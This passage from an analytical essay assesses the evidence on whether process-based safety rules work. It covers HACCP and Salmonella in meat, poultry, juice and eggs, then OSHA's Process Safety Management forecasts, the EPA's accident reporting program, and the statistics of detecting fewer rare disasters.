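They added up these effects for the process regulations and then for the actions that plants had actually taken. Averaged over ground beef, pigs and broilers, the totals were 10.0% and 20.4%. The share due to process regulation is then

10.0 ÷ (10.0 + 20.4) = 33%.

HACCP tasks contributed only 3.5 of the 10 points, and sanitation contributed the rest.

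This calculation compares plants with each other at about the same time, when all of them had HACCP plans, so it does not show how much each cause contributed to the fall in *Salmonella* since 1996. If adopting HACCP had halved contamination at every plant, the regression would not detect the drop, because it measures only the difference between plants that followed their plans well and plants that followed them badly.

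The split also depends on treating a 20% change in one factor as equivalent to a 20% change in another. A ground beef plant that fails 0.7% of its HACCP tasks could aim to fail none, which by the same arithmetic would cut its positive samples by 36%. The share of plants with buyer contracts can't rise by that much, because about three-quarters already had one. Ollinger and Moore argue that the size of the change doesn't matter if it is the same for every factor, but that assumes equal percentage changes are equally realistic.

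Some of the results are also implausible. For cattle, a 20% improvement in everything would supposedly reduce *Salmonella* by 427%, so Ollinger and Moore left cattle out of the averages. They also left out effects in the unexpected direction, but kept effects in the expected direction that were not statistically significant. For instance, broiler plants with no violations of the rules on facilities had more *Salmonella* than other plants, but they did not count this result against regulation in the totals.

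Finally, the model cannot separate the effect of HACCP from that of the *Salmonella* limits. A manager might buy new equipment to satisfy a restaurant chain or to pass the government's tests, and both count as management's own action in the model. Ollinger and Moore think customers mattered more, since they found no documented case of a plant buying equipment to meet the limits, but they acknowledge that they could not measure the difference.

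The study does support the more modest conclusion that in 2000, plants under the same rules differed greatly in how clean their meat was, and that those with demanding customers tended to produce cleaner meat. A regulator should not use the one-third figure to predict what would happen if it introduced or abolished HACCP.

### Naming the worst chicken plants

Until 2008, FSIS did not tell the public which plants had poor *Salmonella* results, so buyers could not distinguish an excellent plant from one that barely passed. The agency then introduced public disclosure in stages. *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) examines the effect on 169 chicken plants from 2000 to 2014.

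FSIS made the first change in 2006, when it replaced its pass-or-fail system with three categories. Plants with no more than half the permitted number of positive samples went into Category 1, other plants that passed went into Category 2, and those that failed went into Category 3. In March 2008, the agency began publishing the names of plants in Categories 2 and 3 on its website. In 2011, it cut the limit from 12 to 5 positive samples out of 51 and stopped naming plants in Category 2.

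The share of samples testing positive fell from 14% to 2% between 2006 and 2014. The researchers compared each plant with itself in other years, which removes the effect of permanent differences between plants. Compared with 2000–05, the odds of a plant having at most two positive samples in 51 were about three times as high in 2008–10 and nearly 14 times as high in 2011–14.

HACCP does not explain this improvement, because these plants had been under the rule for years with no lasting progress. Plants with unusually many HACCP violations also did not have significantly more *Salmonella*. Ollinger and colleagues suggest that chicken plants rely more on automation, chemicals and heat to control *Salmonella*.

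The evidence that disclosure caused the decline is weaker than the overall timing suggests, because much of the decline came in 2006 and 2007, before FSIS had named any plants. Plants may have been preparing for publicity, since the agency had raised the possibility in 2003. But in 2006 it also began sending plants their individual results as soon as they were available, and faster feedback could have helped without any publicity. The further decline after 2011 coincided with a much stricter limit, so disclosure may not have caused that either.

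The study also had no comparison group, because the policy applied to chicken plants nationwide. The researchers doubt that pressure from buyers explains the decline. Walmart started its first comprehensive safety programme for chicken only in 2014, and the federal agency that buys food for school lunches tightened its standards for beef during the period but not for chicken. However, the researchers could not rule out pressure from other buyers or better methods of tracing outbreaks to their source.

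After a year of poor results, a plant's odds of improving were about 48 times those of other plants. This large difference is weak evidence that HACCP rules reduced contamination. A set of 51 samples is small enough for luck to affect the results, so many of these plants would have improved anyway.

Despite these weaknesses, the study is better evidence on disclosure than the research on toxics laws, where planning and public reporting began together. Chicken plants already had HACCP in place, and their contamination fell only after FSIS began to rank plants and prepared to name the bad ones publicly. Disclosure and stricter limits probably reduced contamination when the planning requirement had not. We do not know whether they would have worked as well at plants without HACCP.

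### A limit for chicken parts

In 2016, FSIS introduced Salmonella limits for chicken parts, which is how most Americans buy chicken. The agency expected the limits to reduce contamination by 30%. *Assessing the effectiveness of performance standards for Salmonella contamination of chicken parts* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2021) found that it fell by more than 75%.

The result was far better than predicted, which is a reason to suspect that other factors contributed. FSIS suspected this too, and Food Safety Magazine reports that the agency's possible explanations included stricter requirements from retailers, healthier flocks, environmental changes and a programme that let some plants run their lines faster. NACMCF (2023), the government's advisory committee on microbes in food, also gives the 75% fall as the change from 2012 to 2020, a period that began four years before the limits.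 Plants may have acted early because they expected the limits, but some of the decline could have happened anyway.

Unlike the chloroform from pulp mills, *Salmonella* can arrive on live birds and spread at many points in a plant, so the effect of a contamination limit is hard to predict or to determine afterwards.

FSIS (2024) reports that *Salmonella* prevalence in poultry overall has halved since the agency introduced performance standards, although illness attributed to poultry has not fallen. FSIS judges plants by the share of samples that contain any *Salmonella*, regardless of how much is present or how likely the strain is to make people ill.

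### *Salmonella* policy since 2024

In August 2024, FSIS proposed a framework to deal with these problems. It would have barred the sale of raw chicken and turkey that contained both more than a set amount of *Salmonella* and any of the more dangerous types. This would have given the agency an enforceable limit on the product itself, which it had lacked since the Supreme Beef ruling.

The chicken industry objected. *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products Critical Review* (2025), hosted by the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, described the proposed limit as perhaps the biggest change to meat inspection since HACCP. The reviewer agreed that the existing standards needed updating but argued that the agency's models had too many gaps in their data to predict the effects well. This concern was reasonable because the forecast for chicken parts had been so far off,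 but it applies equally to predictions that a new limit would fail. FSIS withdrew the framework in late April 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine's *30th Anniversary Retrospective*.

The agency has also delayed enforcement of a narrower limit. In 2024, it decided to treat raw breaded and stuffed chicken as adulterated if it contained more than a set level of *Salmonella*. These products often look cooked on the package, so people may not heat them enough. *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* (Beach, 2026) reports that the Department of Agriculture now considers the test methods it approved too prone to false positives. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, called the delay unfounded and asked the department to publish its evidence.

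FSIS has since moved back towards letting plants manage the hazard. Under a voluntary pilot announced on June 26, 2026, raw poultry plants can either measure *Salmonella* at successive points in their process (biomapping) or add at least one validated critical control point to their HACCP plans, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Plants may also ask to test carcasses less often than the rules normally require, and biomapping can support such a request.

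The pilot could improve on earlier data because plants that use biomapping to support a request for less testing must measure how much *Salmonella* is present, not only whether there is any. These measurements would show which processing steps remove bacteria. It will be harder to learn whether the pilot makes chicken safer, because plants volunteer and choose their own approach, and well-run plants may be the most likely to join. FSIS could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing which volunteers start first and using its own tests to compare them with those still waiting.

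## Whether food safety rules reduced illness

The effect of cleaner food on illness is the hardest part of the chain to measure. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* reports that the Department of Agriculture admitted, when it proposed HACCP for meat in 1995, that it did not know enough to predict how much illness the rule would prevent.

Researchers have two main sources of data. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports of outbreaks, in which at least two people fall ill from a common source. Investigators identify the food responsible in about half of confirmed *Salmonella* outbreaks. FoodNet, a surveillance network in ten states, counts laboratory-confirmed infections whether or not they belong to an outbreak, but it does not record which food was responsible. According to FSIS, only about 6% of FoodNet's *Salmonella* cases in 2007 belonged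 to an outbreak, so outbreak reports leave out most confirmed cases.

### Juice, where the rule requires a treatment

The most favourable result for HACCP comes from fruit and vegetable juice. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) applied difference-in-differences to CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. It estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

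The rule covered juice processors nationwide, so the natural comparison is with other foods. The estimate assumes that juice and other foods would have followed parallel trends without the rule. According to Food Safety Magazine, the FDA began work on the rule in 1997, after a series of juice outbreaks, and started to phase it in by firm size in January 2002. Because the data start in 1998, the outbreaks that prompted the rule do not inflate the baseline. If some processors improved as soon as the FDA announced its plans, the estimate of the rule's effect is too low.

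The range of 462 to 508 probably shows how the estimate varied between versions of the model. The true uncertainty must be much wider, because a single large outbreak can make hundreds of people ill.

The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year. Dividing that by about 485 illnesses avoided gives roughly $47,000 per illness, which is a lot for a stomach infection that usually passes. The rule looks worthwhile only if some of the illnesses are severe or if each reported illness represents several unreported ones.

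Juice is a favourable case because the rule requires processors to cut the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold as well as have a plan. The NFPA, a food industry group quoted in Just Food, said this would clearly require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment. It had wanted the FDA to require such a treatment outright, which it thought would work better than HACCP. The Mercatus Center's article, whose author attended an FDA meeting on the rule, agrees: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization."

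Pasteurisation is a validated procedure, and a processor can confirm that it has worked with a thermometer and a clock. A plant that sells raw chicken has no such step, because heating the meat enough to kill the bacteria would cook it. The juice study is therefore good evidence for requiring a treatment that works, perhaps with HACCP to make sure staff apply it every day, but weak evidence for hazard analysis without a required treatment.

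### Eggs, where the effect came before the rule

The FDA's egg rule is more prescriptive. Producers must keep records and have a written plan to prevent *Salmonella* Enteritidis, a type that often spreads through eggs. But they must also take specific measures, such as disinfecting poultry houses that test positive and refrigerating eggs at 45°F within 36 hours of laying, as Food Safety News' *Egg producers implement new Salmonella controls* describes.

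Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, used the same method and years as in their juice study. They estimated that the rule prevented 308 to 434 *Salmonella* illnesses a year by reducing the number of outbreaks rather than their size.

However, no egg producer had to follow the rule in those years. The FDA published its proposal in September 2004 and the final version in July 2009, and the rule took effect for large producers in July 2010, according to News21's *New Egg Safety Rules*. The study's data end in 2008, so it can only measure what happened after the proposal. *A Retrospective Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Proposed Egg Rule* (2014), an earlier version of the study, attributes the decline to the publication of the proposed rule.

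The egg rule may have had an effect before it was final, since the egg producers' trade association said its members had introduced new safety measures while they waited. But the association also said that farmers had followed the requirements "for many years", and if they started before the rule was proposed in 2004, the proposal did not cause the change. The association also had an interest in making its members look careful.

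The size of the effect is also uncertain. The earlier version of the study estimated 410 to 516 fewer illnesses a year, a range that barely overlaps the published one, even though it already accounted for prices, weather and other regulations. A single egg outbreak in 2010 caused 1,939 reported illnesses, according to AAEA's *Did the Salmonella Outbreaks cause Decline in Egg Sales?* That number equals four to six years of the estimated benefit, and the outbreak happened after the period covered by the study's data.

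*How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?* (Lutter, 2015) tested the final rule and reached a less favourable conclusion. The FDA had predicted about 79,000 fewer Enteritidis illnesses a year, a drop of 37%. Lutter compared Enteritidis with other types of *Salmonella*, which is a good comparison because hot weather, careless cooking and changes in laboratory testing should affect all types in much the same way. The data ruled out an effect as large as the FDA's prediction and were consistent with no effect.

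The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If farmers changed their practices between 2004 and 2009, part of the benefit came during Lutter's "before" period, so a comparison around 2010 would miss it. But neither study shows that prescribing specific measures for eggs worked better than HACCP did for juice.

### The estimate of 190,000 fewer cases from chicken

The most quoted figure for meat is that HACCP prevented at least 190,000 cases of *Salmonella* illness from broiler chickens. NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, gives this as the difference between annual cases in 1995 and 2000. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* describes it as a total for 1996 to 2000, but the study compares single years, so the newsletter is probably right.

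Michael Williams and Eric Ebel of FSIS produced the estimate. Williams, in *Simplified Modeling Framework for Microbial Food-Safety Risk Assessments*, explains the method, which starts from this identity:

illnesses = servings × share of servings contaminated × chance that a contaminated serving makes someone ill.

FoodNet did not exist in 1995, so the model works backwards from 2000. FoodNet confirmed between 4,000 and 5,000 cases in 2000, which corresponds to between 600,000 and 2 million cases nationwide, most of them never diagnosed. Judging from outbreak data, chicken caused between 10% and 40% of these. Multiplying the low ends of the last two ranges, and then the high ends, gives between 60,000 and 800,000 illnesses from chicken.

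To narrow this down, the model draws 3 million combinations of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit FoodNet's count. It then uses the change in contamination to calculate how many people got sick from chicken in 1995.

A simplified version shows where the result comes from. Suppose chicken caused 150,000 cases in 2000, and 56% fewer carcasses were contaminated than in 1995. If servings and the risk from each contaminated serving had not changed, the number of cases in 1995 would have been

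150,000 ÷ (1 − 0.56) = 341,000,

which is 191,000 more. The full model also allows for changes in population and in how much chicken people ate.

The model thus assumes that illness falls in proportion to contamination, which a sceptic would question. Williams defends the assumption with FSIS surveys that found no significant change in the number of bacteria per chicken. But the surveys do not show whether the remaining bacteria were of equally dangerous types. The estimate also attributes the whole drop in contamination to the HACCP rule, including its *Salmonella* limits, as any before-and-after comparison would.

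Williams checked the model against other figures. The model implies that salmonellosis from all sources fell by 19% between 1995 and 2000. One CDC estimate of the decline was 8%, with a range of 2% to 15%, and another was 25%. The model's figure lies between the two, but they are so far apart that this is a weak test of the model.

FSIS has used similar calculations to forecast the effects of new rules, and they are easy to get wrong. For its proposed 2024 limit on raw poultry, the agency added separate forecasts for whole chickens, parts and ground chicken to reach about 2,200 illnesses prevented. The review hosted by the National Chicken Council points out that the agency had written in its own risk assessment that the three could not be added. The reviewer calculated that the separate forecasts should have been about 138, 200 and 1,000.

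### Hospital admissions among older Americans

Hospital records go back further than FoodNet, so they can show whether illness was already falling before HACCP. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, used records from Medicare, which covers about 95% of Americans aged 65 or over. They found 27,790 admissions involving *Salmonella* between 1991 and 2004. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, they fitted a trend line whose slope could change at the start of 1997.

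The expected faster decline after 1997 did not appear. Nationally, admissions fell by about 5% a year both before and after that date (p = 0.92 for the change in slope). Simply comparing admissions before and after 1997 would have made HACCP appear to have caused the later decline, which only continued the earlier one.

Chui and colleagues conclude that the impact of HACCP varied by region. The trend changed significantly in only two of nine regions, and in opposite directions. On the Pacific coast, the decline sped up from about 1% to 11% a year. In the East South Central region, which includes Alabama and Tennessee, an annual decline of about 8% stopped. The same federal rule applied in both regions, so local causes seem more likely than HACCP to explain the changes.

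The study doesn't rule out an effect of HACCP. It has no comparison group, and admissions might have stopped falling without the rule. It also treats HACCP as starting everywhere in January 1997, when the largest plants had another year to comply and the smallest had three, so it tests for a change too early. The estimate is imprecise, since the annual decline after 1997 could have been anywhere from about 1% to 7.5%. The records don't show which food or which type of *Salmonella* was responsible, so changes in other foods or types could hide a real improvement in chicken.

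### Why cleaner chicken did not lower the total

The overall rate of confirmed *Salmonella* infections has barely changed since HACCP began. It was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 1997, 14.7 in 2004 and 14.5 in 2016. The poultry industry used this to oppose stricter limits. Critics of the limits calculated that *Salmonella* on chicken had fallen by about 60% without any change in human illness, so they saw no reason to expect another reduction to help.

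FSIS replied in 2011 that the overall rate is the wrong measure because it combines illnesses from all sources. If chicken causes 18% of cases, the estimate from Williams's model, halving the illnesses from chicken lowers the total by only 9%, and an increase from other sources can easily offset that. Some of those sources have nothing to do with meat plants. Backyard poultry flocks, for example, infected 1,253 people in 2026 (Beach 2026, *CDC declares end to Salmonella outbreak traced to backyard flocks*).

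The agency then looked at individual types of *Salmonella*, because some are found mostly in particular foods. For the years 2000 to 2009, it calculated how closely the share of broiler samples with each type followed the rate of human illness from that type. A correlation of 1 would mean that the years fell in the same order on both measures.

| Type | How common on broilers | Correlation with human illness |
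|---|---|---|
| Enteritidis | Very common | 0.81 |
| Heidelberg | Very common | 0.82 |
| Typhimurium | Common | 0.57 (not statistically significant) |
| Newport | Rare | 0.02 |
| Javiana | Almost absent from all meat and poultry | No significant correlation |

Illness from Javiana, a type of Salmonella, doubled over the decade, although FSIS had found it only about 30 times in more than 500,000 meat and poultry samples. This supports the agency's point that other sources can raise total illness while meat gets cleaner.

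Critics responded in WATTAgNet that other foods could also carry Enteritidis or Heidelberg, so a change in illness from either type might not come from chicken. They added that chicken samples contained Enteritidis more often in winter, whereas human cases peak in summer. Illness from Typhimurium and Heidelberg had been declining since 1986, and the decline did not visibly change when HACCP began in 1998. An FSIS committee had also ruled in 2012 that the agency's plant samples could not be used to estimate how common *Salmonella* was nationally.

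The long decline is the critics' best point, and it matches what Chui and colleagues found in the hospital data. The seasonal mismatch is less persuasive because bacteria multiply faster in warm weather, so a contaminated chicken can do more harm in July than in January. The objection to the samples also undermines the critics' case, because the 60% fall in contamination comes from the same testing programme. If the samples cannot show trends, there may be less of a puzzle to explain.

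FSIS called its analysis "weight of evidence" and did not claim proof. It had ten yearly figures for each type, and two series that both fall over such a period will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The agency also had no data on eggs, another source of Enteritidis infections. Lutter's study gives the analysis some independent support, though, because it found that the share of young broilers with Enteritidis had a modest effect on human illness from that type.

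More recent figures weaken the agency's argument about other foods. If chicken had become safer while other sources got worse, chicken's share of illness should have fallen. But *Investigating the differences in Salmonella serovar transmission within broiler production* reports that it rose from 12.7% to 19.7% between 2016 and 2022, while contamination of chicken parts fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. *Salmonella illnesses attributed to chicken have remained unchanged for decades* (Food Safety News, 2025) describes research that found 366 outbreaks from chicken between 1998 and 2022, with 10,344 illnesses, and that the number of outbreaks had stayed largely the same.

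These figures are rough. If the total number of cases stayed constant, the rise in chicken's share means that chicken caused 55% more illness while contamination fell 60%. Each contaminated part would then have become nearly four times as likely to make someone ill, which is implausible. Estimates of each food's share rely heavily on outbreaks, which are few and may not represent the much larger number of isolated cases. Americans also ate more chicken over the 25 years, as Food Safety Magazine notes, and that alone would have raised the number of outbreaks. Still, it is hard to conclude from these data that the large fall in contamination brought a similar fall in illness.

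### When contamination tracks illness

Under Williams's identity, illness falls in proportion to the share of servings contaminated only if people eat the same number of servings and each contaminated serving stays equally dangerous. The second condition is more likely to fail, because FSIS judges plants on whether a sample contains any *Salmonella* at all.

In a hypothetical case, 20 of every 100 chickens carry *Salmonella*. Of these, 16 have a mild type and 4 have a type ten times as likely to make someone ill. If each chicken with the mild type counts as 1 unit of risk, the total risk is 16 + (4 × 10) = 56. Some years later, only 8 chickens are contaminated, but 5 of them carry the dangerous type, so the total is 3 + (5 × 10) = 53. Contamination has fallen by 60%, but risk has fallen by only 5%. If chicken causes 18% of all *Salmonella* cases, the national total falls by about 1%, which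 is too small a change for any surveillance system to detect.

Something like this may have happened. Enteritidis became more common in both broilers and people in the early 2000s, and it alone caused more than a third of the chicken outbreaks in the 25-year study. Regulators would need little new research to decide which types to target. *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, a critique of the agency by the food safety lawyer Marler, points out that the CDC has 42 years of records on the types that make people ill.

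Contamination and illness did fall together when producers targeted a particular type of *Salmonella*. After a large outbreak of the Heidelberg type in 2013, the chicken company responsible vaccinated its flocks, tested its farms and changed its equipment. The share of samples with *Salmonella* at the plants involved fell to 5% or less, and outbreak illnesses from Heidelberg in chicken declined. *An Approach to Describe Salmonella Serotypes of Concern for Outbreaks* gives these and other industry measures as the likely reason, although Heidelberg had been declining for decades.

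The type matters less when a rule removes nearly all the bacteria, as with pasteurised juice, because a product with no detectable *Salmonella* can contain little of any dangerous type. In April 2019, Canada began requiring producers of certain frozen breaded chicken products, such as nuggets, which looked cooked but were raw, to reduce *Salmonella* to undetectable levels by cooking the product, testing it or both. Food Safety Magazine reports that 23% fewer illnesses followed. Food Safety News' *Study shows drop in Salmonella cases after Canadian chicken policy change* (2024) adds that the researchers attributed most of the decline to the policy but acknowledged other possible causes.

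A regulator that relies on a proxy therefore needs to check periodically whether it still tracks the harm, and change it if it doesn't. Food regulators can do this, though imperfectly, because *Salmonella* makes more than a million Americans ill every year. Chemical explosions are too rare for the same check, so a regulator could rely on a misleading proxy for decades without finding out.

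## Whether process safety rules prevent rare disasters

OSHA forecast in 1992 that its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard would eventually prevent 264 deaths a year. The United States counts workplace deaths fairly well, so researchers could check the forecast once the rule had been in force for several years. Seong and Mendeloff (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections*, checked the forecasts for PSM and five other OSHA safety standards of the 1990s. All six were too high, PSM's by a wide margin.

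### How OSHA arrived at 264

OSHA estimated how many deaths the rule would prevent each year by multiplying two doubtful numbers: a baseline (the number of deaths a year without the rule) and a prevention factor (the share of those deaths that the rule would stop).

For the baseline, the agency searched its own accident investigations from 1983 to 1990 in the industries the rule would cover. It found 1,712 deaths that it considered relevant. Employers do not report every death, so it multiplied this total by 1.54 and then divided by eight years:

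1,712 × 1.54 ÷ 8 = 330 deaths a year.

The search was too broad. It counted a death if the file contained any one of several codes suggesting a link to process safety, including "misjudgment of hazardous situation" and codes for missing or broken safety devices. It could therefore count a worker killed by a machine whose guard had been removed, even though no chemical was involved.

Seong and Mendeloff searched the same kind of records for explosions and fires and never found more than about 120 deaths in a year, even though they included California, Delaware and New Jersey, which OSHA had left out because those states already had similar rules. Their count missed some relevant deaths, such as those from toxic gas, so the true baseline was probably above 120. A government survey also gave figures in the same range as OSHA's. But a more reliable national census of workplace deaths began in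 1992, and for the next four years it closely matched OSHA's records on fires and explosions, so the agency had probably missed far fewer deaths than its 1.54 multiplier implied.

OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 40% of deaths in the first five years, or 132 a year, and 80% in the next five, or 264 a year. It expected the effect to grow as more firms finished auditing themselves. One contractor had judged that 80% of deaths were preventable at sites with no safety programme, and 60% at sites with a partial one. Another put the reduction at 16% to 56%. A group representing many of the country's largest firms agreed with the 80% figure. OSHA also defended that figure by pointing to similar percentages it had used for other rules, an argument Seong and Mendeloff criticised as circular.

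Most of these estimates depend on someone judging whether good management would have prevented a past accident, and nearly every accident looks preventable in hindsight. OSHA staff told the researchers that the figures were estimates of what would happen if every firm complied fully, not predictions. Later refinery inspections showed that some of the largest firms were far from full compliance.

### What happened to deaths

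Deaths from fires and explosions in the covered industries fell by about half between 1991 and 1992, the year PSM took effect, and then stopped falling.

The size of the drop is encouraging, but its timing does not fit the theory. The rule took effect in late May 1992, nearly five months into the year, and few firms could have finished the required analyses by December. Deaths should have kept falling over the following years as more firms completed them, but the whole drop came when firms had done the least.

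Some firms may have prepared early, since Congress had ordered the standard in 1990. But the years just before the standard were unusually bad, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. The recession was too mild to explain a drop of this size.

Seong and Mendeloff also compared the three states that already had such rules with the other 47. If the federal standard had saved many lives, deaths should have fallen more in the 47, but the trends were similar. This is the closest thing to a difference-in-differences test of PSM, and it counts against a large effect. The test is rough because they did not calculate whether any difference was statistically significant, three states have few deaths of this kind in a year, and the state rules may still have been taking effect.

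Even if PSM caused the entire drop, and deaths had been at their recorded maximum of 120, it would have prevented about 60 deaths a year from fires and explosions. That is less than half the number forecast for the first five years and less than a quarter of the number forecast for the next five.

The study cannot show that PSM did nothing. Seong and Mendeloff say that designs as simple as theirs may be able to rule out a 70% decline but not necessarily one of 10% or 20%. If 100 people a year would otherwise have died, a 20% decline would save 20 lives a year, and the study might not detect it. Seong and Mendeloff also could not tell whether the forecasts failed because firms ignored the rules or because following them did not help.

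### A rule for a more specific danger

OSHA's 1993 standard on confined spaces seems to have done better. Workers who enter tanks, pits and similar spaces can die from toxic gas or lack of oxygen, so the standard requires employers to control entry with permits. OSHA forecast that the standard would prevent 54 of 63 deaths a year, or 85%.

The new census recorded 38 such deaths in 1992 and 12 in 1999, the year with the fewest. That is a fall of 68%. Seong and Mendeloff think it very plausible that the standard reduced these deaths by more than 50%.

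Their main doubt concerns six states that already had permit rules and so had less to gain. Between 1992 and 1993, deaths fell from 7 to 3 in those states and from 31 to 24 in the other 44. The trends remained similar through 2001. With the six states as a comparison group, the federal standard appears to have achieved little or nothing. Seven deaths are too few to support that conclusion, but the comparison makes "more than 50%" look optimistic.

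The six standards together put the PSM result in context:

| Standard | Deaths OSHA expected to prevent each year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical work practices (1990) | 97 of 235 | Deaths fell 48% between 1985–88 and 1997–2000, but the timing does not match the rule |
| PSM (1992) | 132 of 330, later 264 | Fire and explosion deaths halved from 1991 to 1992, then levelled off |
| Confined spaces (1993) | 54 of 63 | Deaths fell by up to 68% by 1999 |
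| Electric power generation (1994) | About 60 of 86 | Little lasting change until 1997, then a fall from 44 to 29 by 1999 |
| Logging (1995) | 111 of 158 | No sizeable fall |
| Scaffolds (1996) | 47 of 79 | The death rate from falls dropped 21% by 2000 |

OSHA was therefore too optimistic about safety rules in general, so a failed forecast for a management-based rule is not evidence against that type of rule in particular. Its forecasts were least accurate for standards that relied on training, where it tended to assume that trained workers would stop doing dangerous things. Confined spaces may be easier to make safe than refineries, because an employer knows which tank is dangerous and why, while a refinery accident may come from a combination of failures that nobody has thought of.

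### Accidents reported to the environmental agency

The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program (RMP) requires sites to report chemical accidents that kill or injure people, damage property, or force neighbours to evacuate or stay indoors. Each site's first report had to cover the previous five years, which gave researchers a national accident history for roughly 15,000 sites.

In *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006) found no statistically significant trend in either accidents or injuries in that history between 1995 and 1999. They thought this fell short of what the agencies had expected.

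The figures provide almost no evidence about the RMP itself, because the EPA issued the rule in June 1996 and gave sites three years to comply, so nearly all of these accidents came before the deadline. They are more relevant to PSM. Under OSHA's forecast, deaths should have fallen from 60% of the old level in the first five years to 20% in the next five, a drop of two-thirds that would have begun in the middle of this period. Accidents need not fall as fast as deaths, and many RMP sites are farm suppliers and waterworks rather than chemical plants, but a change that large should have had some visible effect on the figures. Sites may also have forgotten or lost records of their older accidents, which would hide an improvement.

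The European record was no better. The European Union passed its first major-accident law in 1982 and named it after Seveso, the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. That law focused on technical measures, and its 1996 replacement, Seveso II, also required the most dangerous sites to have a safety management system. Rosenthal and colleagues cite analyses of the EU's accident database that found no significant fall in the rate of major accidents over the previous 10 to 20 years, and no change in their average severity. Safety can improve without a fall in recorded accidents if industry is growing or sites are reporting more fully, but these figures don't support the claim that the laws had worked.

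European officials had justified the new requirements by finding that management failures contributed to more than 85% of reported accidents. If the same failures were just as common at plants that had never had an accident, they would not explain why some plants had accidents and others did not. Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a study that could test this by comparing the management of plants that had accidents with that of similar plants that had none.

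They saw two possible explanations for the disappointing figures: either management systems do not prevent major accidents, or the rules had not led firms to adopt effective systems. They favoured the second, as did most practitioners. The refinery inspections support it, because they found missing procedures and hazard findings that had not been resolved. But this explanation can be tested only if someone can identify an effective system before an accident happens. They acknowledged that neither the EU nor the EPA had written its requirements in a way that made this possible.

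The most favourable result comes from the next round of reports, filed in 2004 and 2005. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) mentions that injury rates from RMP accidents had fallen significantly since the first round. This time the rule was in force, so it may have contributed to the fall. But this is a before-and-after comparison without a group of similar unregulated sites, so it can't show whether rates would have fallen anyway.

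### Whether a low injury rate means a low risk of explosion

If plants with few everyday injuries also had few major accidents, regulators could use the injury rate as a convenient proxy for disaster risk, since injuries are common and employers already record them. Many safety professionals believe that low rates of injuries and of major accidents depend on the same careful culture.

Elliott and colleagues tested this by matching RMP accident reports from 1996 to 2000 with the work injuries and illnesses that the same sites reported to OSHA. They could match 1,086 sites, mostly larger manufacturers. The average site reported 3.4 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers.

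At first, sites that had suffered a serious accident unexpectedly seemed to have lower rates of injury and illness. They averaged 2.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, compared with 3.5 at the other sites. An accident counted as serious if it involved a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage.

This was mostly because sites with high injury rates tended to do different work. Poultry plants injure many workers but hold relatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals, whereas petrochemical plants do the opposite. The researchers therefore gave each site a hazard score. For every listed chemical, they counted how many times its reporting threshold would have to double to reach the largest amount on site, and added up the results. A site with 40,000 pounds of a chemical whose threshold is 10,000 pounds scores

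log₂(40,000 ÷ 10,000) = 2

for that chemical.

Among sites with similar scores, injury rates had no statistically significant relationship with either serious accidents or accidents that hurt someone. Weak evidence suggested that sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers had more accidents that hurt someone (p = 0.14). A very high injury rate might therefore be a warning, but a low rate is not evidence that a site will avoid accidents.

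The study had only 53 sites with a serious accident, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Most of these accidents were also far less severe than the disasters PSM is meant to prevent. Among all sites that reported to the EPA, only about one in 900 had a fatal accident in those years.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, shows what can happen when a company relies on this proxy. BP had been working on personal safety and had considerably reduced its injury rates. An independent panel led by James Baker, which Elliott and colleagues quote, concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence that it was managing its processes safely.

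Something similar may have happened at Longford in Australia, where explosions at an Esso gas plant in 1998 killed two workers and cut off Melbourne's gas for 19 days. That plant also had an otherwise excellent safety record. These two cases show that a good record can be misleading, but not how often it is, because they were picked for ending in disaster.

Most workplace injuries are things like falls, cuts and strains, which a company can prevent with handrails and gloves, but those measures won't stop a tank from overfilling. Preventing injuries also saves money quickly by lowering workers' compensation costs, while the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may be decades away. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian researcher whom Elliott and colleagues cite, argues that firms focus on what is measured and neglect the rest, so a campaign against lost-time injuries can make managers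 complacent about major hazards.

For this reason, the evidence that California's workplace safety programmes reduced injuries where employers did the required work does not show that PSM prevents explosions. A study of PSM that measured only injury rates would not show this either.

### How long it takes to detect an effect on disasters

Disasters are so rare that chance has a large effect on how many occur, which makes it hard to judge the rules by counting disasters instead.

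Suppose an industry has two disasters a year on average, and a new rule cuts this to one. Over five years we would expect ten disasters without the rule and five with it. If disasters happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* disasters when we expect λ is

P(*k*) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

A researcher first has to decide how few disasters would count as evidence that the rule worked. By convention, the result should have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the rule did nothing. If ten disasters are expected without the rule, the chance of five or fewer is 6.7%, and the chance of four or fewer is 2.9%. The researcher therefore needs to see four or fewer disasters to conclude that the rule worked.

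With the rule in force we expect five, and the chance of four or fewer is then 44%. A rule that prevents half of all disasters is therefore more likely than not to fail the test. More years of data help, but only if the effect is large:

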